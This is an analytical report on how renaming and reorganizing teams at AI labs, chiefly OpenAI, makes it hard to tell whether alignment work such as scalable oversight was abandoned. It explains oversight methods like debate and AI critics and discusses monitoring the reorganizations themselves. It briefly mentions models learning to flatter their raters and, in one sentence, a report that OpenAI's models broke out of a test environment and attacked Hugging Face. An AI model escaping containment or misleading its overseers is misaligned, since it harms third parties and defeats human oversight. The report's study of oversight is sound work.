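# Team renaming and reorganization as confounds in measuring whether AI labs have abandoned alignment agendas

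## What abandoning an alignment agenda means and why outsiders struggle to measure it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Journalists, policy analysts and academics outside these labs rarely see the researchers' daily work. When they see a team disappear, its leader leave or papers on its subject become rarer, they sometimes conclude that the lab has abandoned a line of alignment research.

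A lab that closes an alignment team may have abandoned the team's agenda, but the members may be continuing the same work elsewhere in the company. A lab can also keep a team's name while its members turn to something else. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems when the supervisors cannot reliably judge the systems' work unaided. It is a good example of the difficulty because labs have pursued it under several names and the term's meaning has changed.

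### Work that the supervisor cannot check

A standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, 2022) points out that this method assumes people can accurately evaluate what the model has done. People are bad at evaluating some tasks, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase, and a model trained on mistaken ratings may learn to tell its raters what they want to hear. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No person could reliably tell whether that code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

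*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, gives a more everyday example. An AI drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few suspect lines that a person could quickly judge. The example assumes, as most of the field does, that checking work is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly and gives an exception. A yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to find, but checking becomes easier than finding again if the user also asks for an explanation.

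Four methods recur in this literature:

- An AI critic is a model trained to point out errors in another model's output so that people can judge it better; OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that critiques raised the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average.
- In debate, the subject of *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models argue opposing answers before a weaker judge, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.
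- In a prover-verifier game, such as the one that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran on school mathematics, one model writes solutions while a weaker model learns to tell correct ones from deceptive ones, which pushes the writer towards solutions that are easy to check.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels, in the hope that the strong model will do better than its teacher.

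### Agenda, team, label and effort

Reports that a lab has dropped its alignment work tend to conflate the agenda, the team, the label and the effort, which can change separately. An agenda consists of a problem, a family of methods for solving it and a reason to expect them to work, whatever team pursues it. For scalable oversight, the problem is that the supervisor cannot check the model's work, the methods are mostly those described above, and the reason is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A team is a group of employees with a manager and a place in the organization. A label is a name under which a lab presents work, such as a team name, a keyword or a blog category. Effort is the researcher time and compute that a lab spends on the agenda.

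OpenAI's 2022 alignment team had two halves, as Jan Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, then GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that had not yet arisen. After ChatGPT succeeded, the practical work spread to many other teams and involved more than a hundred people by Leike's estimate, while the scalable half became the Superalignment team. Anyone who used the old alignment team to measure practical alignment would have concluded that the work had stopped when it was actually growing. But Leike also described the practical work as improving RLHF and turning the models into a good product, so some of those hundred people may have been using the same technique for a different aim.

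Research labels can change even when nobody changes jobs. Google DeepMind uses "amplified oversight" for much the same research as "scalable oversight", so a search for one phrase can miss work that uses only the other. Members of LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their field, maintain an entry called *Scalable Oversight*. In December 2025 the entry described scalable oversight as an approach to AI control, the branch of safety research concerned with containing models that may be working against their operators, and a footnote said that people used to class it under alignment. By April 2026 the entry instead defined it as the problem of reliably supervising AIs as they become smarter than humans. Both versions named the same variants, including debate. An analyst who sorted papers by the forum's categories would have had to move the whole subject out of alignment and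 perhaps back again, without any change in the research itself.

### A test for what belongs to the agenda

A claim that a lab has stopped doing scalable oversight needs a definition that does not depend on the label, and the published definitions differ. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the phrase for a problem caused by the overseer's limited time. In its example, a user could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office by inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the overseer's limited ability and defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Comprehension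 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still quotes both definitions side by side.

The following test is this report's own, built from the later definitions. Work belongs to the scalable-oversight agenda if it meets all three conditions:

- (a) the overseer is weaker or less informed than the system it oversees;
- (b) the method gives the overseer help that it would otherwise lack;
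- (c) the method's designers intend it to keep working as the gap between overseer and system grows.

Condition (a) follows Bowman and colleagues, who are concerned with models that have important knowledge or capabilities people lack. Condition (b) comes from Leike and colleagues, who wanted to help users evaluate outcomes in domains too complex for people to evaluate directly. Leike still held this view in 2023, when he told AXRP that scalable oversight is a portfolio of techniques that use AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks. Both papers support condition (c). Bowman and colleagues ask for supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human level, and Leike and colleagues regard any solution that doesn't scale with the agents as a stopgap.

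Condition (a) has to include artificial gaps, or it would exclude most of the experiments in the field. Bowman and colleagues used sandwiching, a design in which the model is better at a task than the human participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers score the answers afterwards. In their trial, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Condition (a) also includes the gaps other researchers create by hiding a text from the judge or using a small model as the judge.

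Ordinary RLHF fails (b) because the rater works unaided. The 2016 proposals for the office robot mostly fail it too. They stretch a few careful verdicts over many training episodes by learning substitutes that are easier to obtain, which leaves the user no better at judging an office. The contract is a borderline case, since lawyers could check it themselves given enough months. It passes because they could not do so in a practical amount of time without the second model.

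Weak-to-strong generalization is hard to classify as scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues had a model of roughly GPT-2's ability label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the difference between its weak teacher's performance and its own performance after training on correct labels. With an added training term that rewarded confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%, although no method worked consistently in every setting. As in scalable oversight, the overseer is weaker than the model and the research is aimed at superhuman models, but here the overseer gets no help. Burns and colleagues draw this contrast with scalable oversight, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers the work as a way to sidestep improving human oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), however, includes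 it in scalable oversight without comment. A fair count would list it on a separate line, because a lab that moved its researchers from debate to weak-to-strong generalization would have kept the problem and changed the methods, which neither "continued" nor "abandoned" describes well.

The weakest part of the test is (c), which depends on what researchers say they intend. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes, in a list of arguments it calls dubious, the claim that scalable oversight is just late-stage capabilities work, because any developer of sufficiently advanced AI will need better feedback than crowdworkers can supply. If so, a product team that wanted only a better product could meet all three conditions. The test would count its work, which seems acceptable for the narrow purpose of finding out whether the research continues. But anyone who applies the test should record separately what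 the work is for, since a change of purpose is one form of drift, used below to mean a real change in what a lab does on an agenda. The opposite of drift is relabelling, a change of name with little or no change in the work.

### Four outcomes

"Abandoned" is too coarse a word for what can happen to an agenda at a lab. Four outcomes cover most cases:

- Continued: the lab spends about as much effort as before on work that passes the test, whatever it now calls the work.
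- Narrowed: the lab still does such work, but with less effort, with fewer of the methods or for a more limited purpose.
- Moved to another institution: the work ends or dwindles at the lab, and people elsewhere, often the same people, carry it on.
- Stopped: the work ends at the lab and nobody takes it up elsewhere.

A lab has abandoned scalable oversight if the work has stopped or moved entirely elsewhere, but the agenda is dead only if the work has stopped. The outcomes can also be mixed, as when a lab keeps one method and a departing researcher takes another to a university.

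All four concern research. Whether a lab uses the methods in its products is a poor guide to abandonment, because a lab cannot withdraw something it never deployed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that, as of October 2026, there was no known documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

### Why a reorganization confounds the measurement

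Outsiders cannot observe effort, so they rely on indicators: team names, reporting lines, departures and paper counts. What an indicator shows depends on effort and on two other quantities:

indicator = visibility × effort + unrelated work carrying the same label

Visibility is the share of the effort that the indicator picks up, between 0 and 1. If the indicator is a headcount, effort and unrelated work are also measured in researchers. If it is a count of papers, effort means the number of papers the researchers' work would yield if they published all of it. An outsider who knows only the indicator can't calculate effort, because visibility and unrelated work are also unknown. Outsiders usually compare the indicator at two dates and attribute the difference to effort, which works only if visibility and unrelated work have stayed the same in between.

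Two invented examples show how far off the comparison can be. In the first, a lab has 20 researchers working on scalable oversight, all in a team with a recognizable name. When the lab dissolves the team, 5 of them move to other work and 15 continue, but only 3 of those 15 are in a group whose name still indicates their work to outsiders. In the second, a lab has a team called "alignment" whose 20 members all work on scalable oversight. Two years later the team has 25 members, but only 5 of them still work on scalable oversight.

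| | Dissolved team, before | Dissolved team, after | Team that kept its name, before | Team that kept its name, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (researchers on the agenda) | 20 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Visibility | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated work under the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Indicator (researchers under the label) | 20 | 3 | 20 | 25 |

At the lab that dissolved its team, effort falls by 25% but the indicator falls by 85%, because visibility has also dropped to a fifth of its earlier level (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15). At the lab that kept the name, effort falls by 75% while the indicator rises by 25%. A newspaper relying only on team rosters would report a collapse at the first lab, where most of the work survived, and growth at the second, where most of it ended.

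At best, the indicator gives an outsider a lower bound on effort, with no upper bound. Suppose the outsider knows that the 3 visible researchers at the dissolved team's lab really do work on scalable oversight. Then effort is at least 3, but it could be 6 if visibility is 50%, or still the full 20 if visibility has fallen to 15%. Where unrelated work may share the label, as it does in the team of 25, the indicator doesn't give even a lower bound.

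A confound is a factor that influences both the thing under study and the sign people use to measure it, so the sign can change for reasons other than a change in the thing itself. When a lab breaks up a team, its members lose the name that made them easy to find. At the same time, some of them get new managers with other priorities, or product duties that take up part of their week. The agenda's visibility and the effort spent on it then fall together, and outsiders cannot tell how much each has fallen. Timing does not separate the two because both change at once, and later rosters and paper counts do not help because they reflect both changes. A lab whose management has lost interest in an agenda is presumably also more likely to break up the team, so dismissing every reorganization as relabelling is as large a mistake as treating each one as an abandonment.

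A merger can change an indicator even if researchers' work stays the same. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group. The count excludes Google Brain before the merger and includes all of Google DeepMind afterwards. This rule is reasonable and openly stated, but it can raise DeepMind's total without any increase in safety research. If a Google Brain researcher published one safety paper in March 2023 and a similar one in June, only the June paper would count toward DeepMind's total.

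Wildlife biologists have long faced the same problem. *The risks of learning* discusses how animal counts mix up changes in a population with changes in how easily observers detect it, which matters to managers who need to know whether a threatened species is recovering. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander* states that using raw counts requires detection to be constant, on average, across whatever the researcher compares, and that with amphibians it often is not. Biologists can avoid this assumption by marking and recapturing animals, which lets them estimate detection separately from numbers. The salamander researchers recaptured too few animals for that, so they used counts and had to assume that any trend in detection was small compared with the trend in the population. For a lab's published research, double coding (classifying the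 same outputs once by label and once by content) can provide the separate estimate of visibility.

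## Team names: what the closing of a named team shows

A team's name is the easiest indicator for outsiders to follow, because companies announce new teams and reporters notice when they close. OpenAI closed three named teams between May 2024 and February 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Only Superalignment had scalable oversight in its mandate. AGI Readiness gave policy advice and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, so their closures are weak evidence about whether OpenAI kept up its technical alignment research. Press coverage still tended to treat the closures as a series. For example, NBC DFW ran a CNBC article about the second closure under the headline *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*.

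### Superalignment

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. They gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that research.

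The plan had five lines of work: scalable oversight, research on how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise, automated search for problematic behavior, automated search for problems in a model's internal workings, and deliberately training misaligned models to check whether the team's techniques caught them. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the team's closure which of these had lost people. Leike and Sutskever also expected many other teams at OpenAI to contribute, so even at the team's height, some of the work may have been done outside it.

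The launch was partly a change of name. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites a tweet by Leike saying that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI added researchers from elsewhere in the company and promised the effort a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Leike told AXRP that summer that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. Anyone who dated the research from the announcement would have counted all 20 as new effort, although many had already been working on alignment under the older name. Those researchers had pursued the agenda before it had its own team, so they could in principle continue after the team closed.

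The team lasted ten and a half months, just over a fifth of its planned time. On May 17, 2024, after both leaders had resigned, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts" instead of keeping it as a separate unit. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder.

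Both descriptions of the closure can be true. OpenAI's wording would fit whether 20 people continued their projects under new managers or only a handful did and the rest moved to other work. By August, several safety researchers had left the company, including Schulman (Fortune, 2024). Unless OpenAI replaced them, the surviving effort was probably smaller than the original team's, but outsiders can't estimate how much smaller from the announcement.

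The date of the closure is also imprecise. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganization started before the resignations that headlines presented as its cause. The company gave this account during a week of bad publicity, but Leike's parting posts, quoted by NBC DFW, also suggest that the trouble began earlier. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. The work was apparently short of resources while the team still had its name, leaders and public goal. An analyst who compares output before and after May 17 would therefore put some of the decline in the wrong period.

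In July 2025, fourteen months after the closure, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that alignment was now part of the company's core business and no longer the concern of one team. Pachocki added that the risks he and his colleagues had imagined two years earlier were mostly theoretical, but that many alignment problems had since become practical.

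Chen and Pachocki's account agrees with what OpenAI said in May 2024. They were in a position to know whether the work had survived, but they also had an obvious interest in saying that it had. The larger difficulty is that "alignment" at OpenAI also covered the practical work on current models that had spread through the company before Superalignment began. That work alone could make their statement entirely true, even if nobody at the company were still studying how to supervise systems much more capable than their overseers.

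Pachocki's remark about practical problems gives some reason to suspect a change of purpose. Superalignment's founders had aimed at superintelligence because it was the harder target, and work meant only to fix the current product falls outside the scalable-oversight agenda. The interview is therefore good evidence that OpenAI still considered alignment important, but weak evidence that it had continued this agenda.

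### AGI Readiness

The second team to close, AGI Readiness, did a different kind of work. It advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared to handle increasingly powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024 that he was resigning and that the company would distribute his staff among other teams.

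Brundage said that AGI Readiness and his earlier team, Policy Research, started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outside testers try to make models misbehave. The two teams also drove the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI has run on it. They published on regulation and compute governance, which is policy aimed at the hardware AI needs. This is safety work but not scalable oversight, so the closing of AGI Readiness should not change a count of scalable-oversight researchers.

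In his post, Brundage said he had managed dozens of people during his six years at the company, but he did not say how many were on his last team. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out what share of the team kept working on its old subjects.

According to Brundage, the economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. For that group, this looks mostly like a change of manager. Brundage was also arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team his colleague Josh Achiam was building. It was less clear what would happen to the remaining work. One policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards and told colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place inside the company for that kind of work. Reassigned employees stay at the company, but they may not be able to keep working on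 the same research questions.

Much of the narrowing had also happened before the closure. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes how Brundage went over the years from working on safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance to working only on preparation for a possible superhuman AI. Senior policy hires, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, took over some of his near-term policy research. The economics group stopped reporting to him shortly before he resigned. A timeline based on team names would date all of these changes to a single week in October 2024.

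Meyer presents the closure as a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety. Brundage, however, said he was leaving because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and because he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. His reasons are partly a criticism, since he wrote that the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. But he planned to continue his policy research at a nonprofit, and OpenAI offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models, although he had not decided whether to accept. Some of the agenda thus moved elsewhere within the company, and some probably left with him. In a statement to CNBC, OpenAI praised his plans for independent research and wished him well but gave no information about the projects he was leaving behind.

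### Mission Alignment and the error of name

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Mission Alignment on September 25, 2024, with Achiam as its leader. It closed about 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the closing in February 2026, adding that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". In a blog post that Data Phoenix quotes, he said he would support OpenAI's mission by studying how the world will change, and presented the new job as continuing the same cause.

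Judging by two published descriptions, the team was concerned with OpenAI's conduct rather than that of its models, so "alignment" in its name did not have its usual technical meaning. Platformer describes a team created to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix describes a group of six or seven people who helped explain the mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public. It adds that the team was supposed to ensure some aspects of safe and trustworthy development, for instance by checking that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission.

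Several early press reports described Mission Alignment with text from a job posting for OpenAI's Alignment team, which was a separate group. Copies of TechCrunch's report circulate with two different opening descriptions of the team, which suggests that someone revised the text, but the copies alone don't show whether TechCrunch issued a correction. A reader of the version based on the job posting would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had just shut down its technical alignment research, when the group described in the posting still existed under its own name.

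The last term in the formula for an indicator is unrelated work that carries the same label. Suppose an analyst searches for closed OpenAI teams with "alignment" in their names and adds up the staff. Superalignment had about 20 people, by Leike's figure from 2023, and Mission Alignment had 7, who did not work on technical alignment. Including them brings the total to about 27, which is about 35% too high. The analyst could avoid this error in a few minutes by reading each team's founding announcement. News stories about a closure are a worse source for a team's mandate, because reporters often write them quickly and take their descriptions from what the company has online.

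The history of AGI Readiness makes team names still harder to use as evidence. Brundage planned for his projects to move to Mission Alignment, but that team closed less than a year and a half after AGI Readiness did. The projects may have ended when AGI Readiness closed, ended when Mission Alignment closed, or continued in a third team. The list of closed teams would be the same in each case.

### What outsiders can conclude from a closure

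Closing a named team can leave the public without an identifiable group to hold responsible for the team's goals, even if every member keeps the same work. Superalignment had a deadline, July 2027, and a standard of success. In a footnote to the announcement, Leike and Sutskever wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that they had solved it. After OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, no identifiable group had to meet that deadline or produce that evidence, though OpenAI could still have wanted the same result.

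Superalignment also lost the two leaders publicly associated with its work. Schulman took over Leike's role but left for Anthropic in August. The leader of AGI Readiness left and his staff dispersed, while the leader of Mission Alignment stayed but his staff no longer worked under him. Outsiders could no longer direct questions about any of the three teams' work to the person who had publicly taken responsibility for it.

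A named team also makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. Fortune (2024) reported that Superalignment never received the compute OpenAI had promised. It could report this because the team had an allocation, which half a dozen people who knew the team's work could compare with the pledge. Once a company spreads researchers across other groups, it is much harder to tell what resources the agenda receives, perhaps even for the company's own managers.

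Companies and their critics disagree about how much this matters. Google and Meta have also scattered safety teams, and Axios reports that all these companies defended the change by saying that safety work should happen throughout the company rather than in an isolated team. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's history only partly supports the critics. The team had a name, two prominent leaders and a written promise of compute, but by Leike's account it still struggled to get what it needed. Having a separate team did not protect the research, though it did make the shortage visible. The companies may well be right that scattering safety work does the most good for methods that are ready to use on current models, but their argument does not explain how outsiders could check that the work is still going on.

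The closure of a team does not show whether its research has ended, how much effort remains, which projects survived or when any decline began. Superalignment's closure came alongside its leaders' resignations, further departures over the summer and complaints about compute. Together these make it unlikely that the closure was only relabelling. They fit a narrowing of the agenda or a partial move to other institutions better than a complete stop, since OpenAI kept at least some of the staff and put a new person in charge of alignment. But most of that judgment depends on evidence other than the closure itself. For Mission Alignment, the only news was that seven people had changed teams, so we should infer almost nothing about technical alignment research.

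### When the name survives

The opposite error is to assume that an agenda or mandate is intact because its name is still in use. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows how much can change under one name in a few months. OpenAI created it in May 2024, shortly after dissolving Superalignment, to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all its projects. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead the committee and called it a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled. That description is misleading because Superalignment was supposed to invent methods for controlling very capable systems, and an advisory committee cannot replace a group of researchers. Anyone who took the committee for Superalignment's successor would have recorded the agenda as continuing, although the committee's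 creation was no evidence of that.

The committee finished a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards, and in September the company announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, NBC DFW reports. The committee kept its name even though it went from one the chief executive was to lead to one that was supposed to be independent. This change seems to have made the oversight stronger on paper. Researchers would miss it if they looked only for concealed decline or tracked only whether the committee still existed.

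OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models, kept its name through a change of leadership. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job focused on AI reasoning, and told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety. OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its duties in August 2026, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Madry's move may not have changed the team's mandate, but the fact that the team kept its name for those two years does not prove that the mandate stayed the same.

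The name "Alignment" is the hardest case for scalable oversight. OpenAI had an alignment team in 2022, and it had an Alignment team in early 2026, when reporters mistook Mission Alignment for it. Between those dates, the original team's work split in two, and Superalignment was formed and disbanded. The later team could have inherited all of Superalignment's agenda, one of its five lines of work, or mainly the practical work on current models. The name fits all three possibilities, so an analyst would have to read the team's research and apply the test for scalable oversight to it.

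## Org charts: merged reporting lines, scattered duties and control of compute

A company can change which managers its teams report to without renaming any team, and outsiders often learn of the change only when someone leaks a memo. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also had research duties. A month later, the company and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether one of those teams still existed.

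### What changes when safety joins research

Moving a safety unit into a research division changes who settles disagreements. Suppose the head of safety wants another month to test a model and the head of research wants to release it now. If both report to the chief executive, the chief executive hears both sides. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the head of research can refuse the extra month, and the chief executive may never learn of the request.

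The head of research will usually also set the safety unit's priorities and decide how much compute it gets. A team that wants to run debate experiments then competes for chips with the teams training the next model, and the person choosing between them is responsible for both. This arrangement can also help the safety team. A head of research who takes safety seriously can assign dozens of people to it without negotiating with another division, and safety researchers may get to study a model while its developers can still change how they train it.

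Some powers of delay lie outside these reporting lines. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board. Lopatto and Field, who covered Elon Musk's 2026 court case against the company, report that the committee's chair said during the case that it had formally used such a power. A board committee may be able to hold up a release no matter whom the safety teams report to, but that does not give a research agenda any staff or chips.

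After a merger, outsiders can still count job titles, papers and whatever totals the company announces, but the totals are hard to use. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, from techyes.pages.dev, summarizes testimony about OpenAI's safety groups by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, at the same trial. The 200 includes people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it, but comparing the two figures does not show that its research had grown eightfold.

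Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do. This is better evidence than a press statement, since he was testifying in court, but "some" doesn't indicate how many people were doing that work. He described the current alignment team as helping to train models in ways that "align with human values". That sounds more like practical work on current models than research on supervising stronger ones, although a one-line summary can easily leave something out.

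### The July 2026 merger

Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported the merger on July 10, 2026, after seeing a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, whose title would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, took over his job on an interim basis and would report to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

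Chen's first reason, given in the memo, was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". His second, given in a statement to Wired, was that safety work should be integrated with the development of the most advanced models and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

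Both reasons are plausible. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a safety team that first sees each one shortly before launch has little time to change anything. But a faster schedule makes each delay more damaging to the company, and the executives who would have to approve a delay are now also responsible for the research schedule. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports a similar objection from critics, who argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

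The merger may have changed little for scalable oversight. Glaese already held a research post and led alignment, which suggests that alignment research was inside the research division before July. The teams that moved were mainly Heidecke's. The Next Web lists his responsibilities as model alignment, reward systems that use written rules, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Model alignment could include some scalable oversight, but the other two mostly concern training and testing current models. An analyst who dated a decline in scalable-oversight research from July 10 would need evidence that its researchers changed managers, projects or budgets that week.

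The Next Web also says the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead. If so, the July change partly restored an older arrangement, and a comparison of the company before and after July would not be between a fully separate safety unit and a merged one.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganization. The reorganization is more relevant to scalable oversight than Heidecke's departure because it involves the people most likely to do that research. But it is unclear from this account whether they were changing projects or only managers.

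### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report drew particular attention because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that same month and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, summarized a Financial Times account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

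OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain. Constantin added the reply to her article and noted that both accounts had specialists leading the work in separate subjects. She also acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

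The accounts also seem to agree that the team lost its leader. Dylan Scandinaro had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. According to Adnkronos' Italian report, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, he is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. This is one of the three subjects in OpenAI's statement, so he may be one of the research leaders mentioned there.

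The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI can truthfully say that the Preparedness team still exists if the name means the people who assess catastrophic risks. If a team needs its own manager and a place in the organization, specialists spread across several groups no longer form one. Jain could be that manager, but she also runs the rest of safety, so Preparedness would then have become part of a larger group.

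The rest of the disagreement is factual. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) states that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change to the team. The Financial Times described a wider change, in which OpenAI assigned the team's duties to staff in other teams. Four facts would show which account is closer to the truth:

- whether anyone has succeeded Scandinaro as head of Preparedness;
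- which managers the biology, cyber and self-improvement specialists reported to in June, and which they reported to in August;
- how many people worked on these assessments in each month, and whether they have since taken on other duties;
- who now combines the specialists' findings into a single judgment about a model, and whether that person can hold back its release.

The last of these probably matters most for safety. A model might be only moderately good at hacking and at improving itself, so neither specialist would raise an alarm. But it could still be dangerous if it used its hacking skill to get more computing power for its own improvement. Someone has to be responsible for noticing this combination, whether or not their team is called Preparedness.

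News outlets and databases recorded the dispute differently. Engadget apologized for its original story, calling it inaccurate, while the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article. The AI-generated summary on OECD's incident monitor, dated August 16, presents the dissolution as fact. An analyst using that summary would count one more closed safety team than an analyst using Engadget's correction. The correction does not settle the matter either, since Engadget made it after hearing from OpenAI and cites no other source.

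The dispute concerns risk assessment, not scalable oversight, and OpenAI gave the two to different teams from the start. techyes.pages.dev's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) describes the company assigning safety assessments to Preparedness and the alignment of AI smarter than people to Superalignment. Even if OpenAI did disband Preparedness, a count of its scalable-oversight researchers should stay the same.

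### The 20% pledge

Compute is often a better test of a lab's commitment than its org chart. Experiments on large language models need chips, and a lab cannot supply them by renaming a team or changing its manager. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the promised 20%. The same person gave three possible readings. The table shows how much compute each would have required, as a percentage of one year's use of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In the last row, the fourth-year figure is the amount needed to bring the total to 20%.

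| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Mostly in the final year | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% | 20% |

The most generous reading would have given the team four times as much compute as the others. The difference was even larger in the first year, the only one that mattered because OpenAI closed Superalignment before that year ended. By then, the team should have been receiving 20%, 5% or as little as 1%, depending on the reading.

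All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That share would break the promise on either of the first two readings. On the third, it would be on schedule because most of the compute was due in a later year, but OpenAI dissolved the team before that year. Older chips also do less work per hour, so a percentage of chips would overstate the team's share of computing power.

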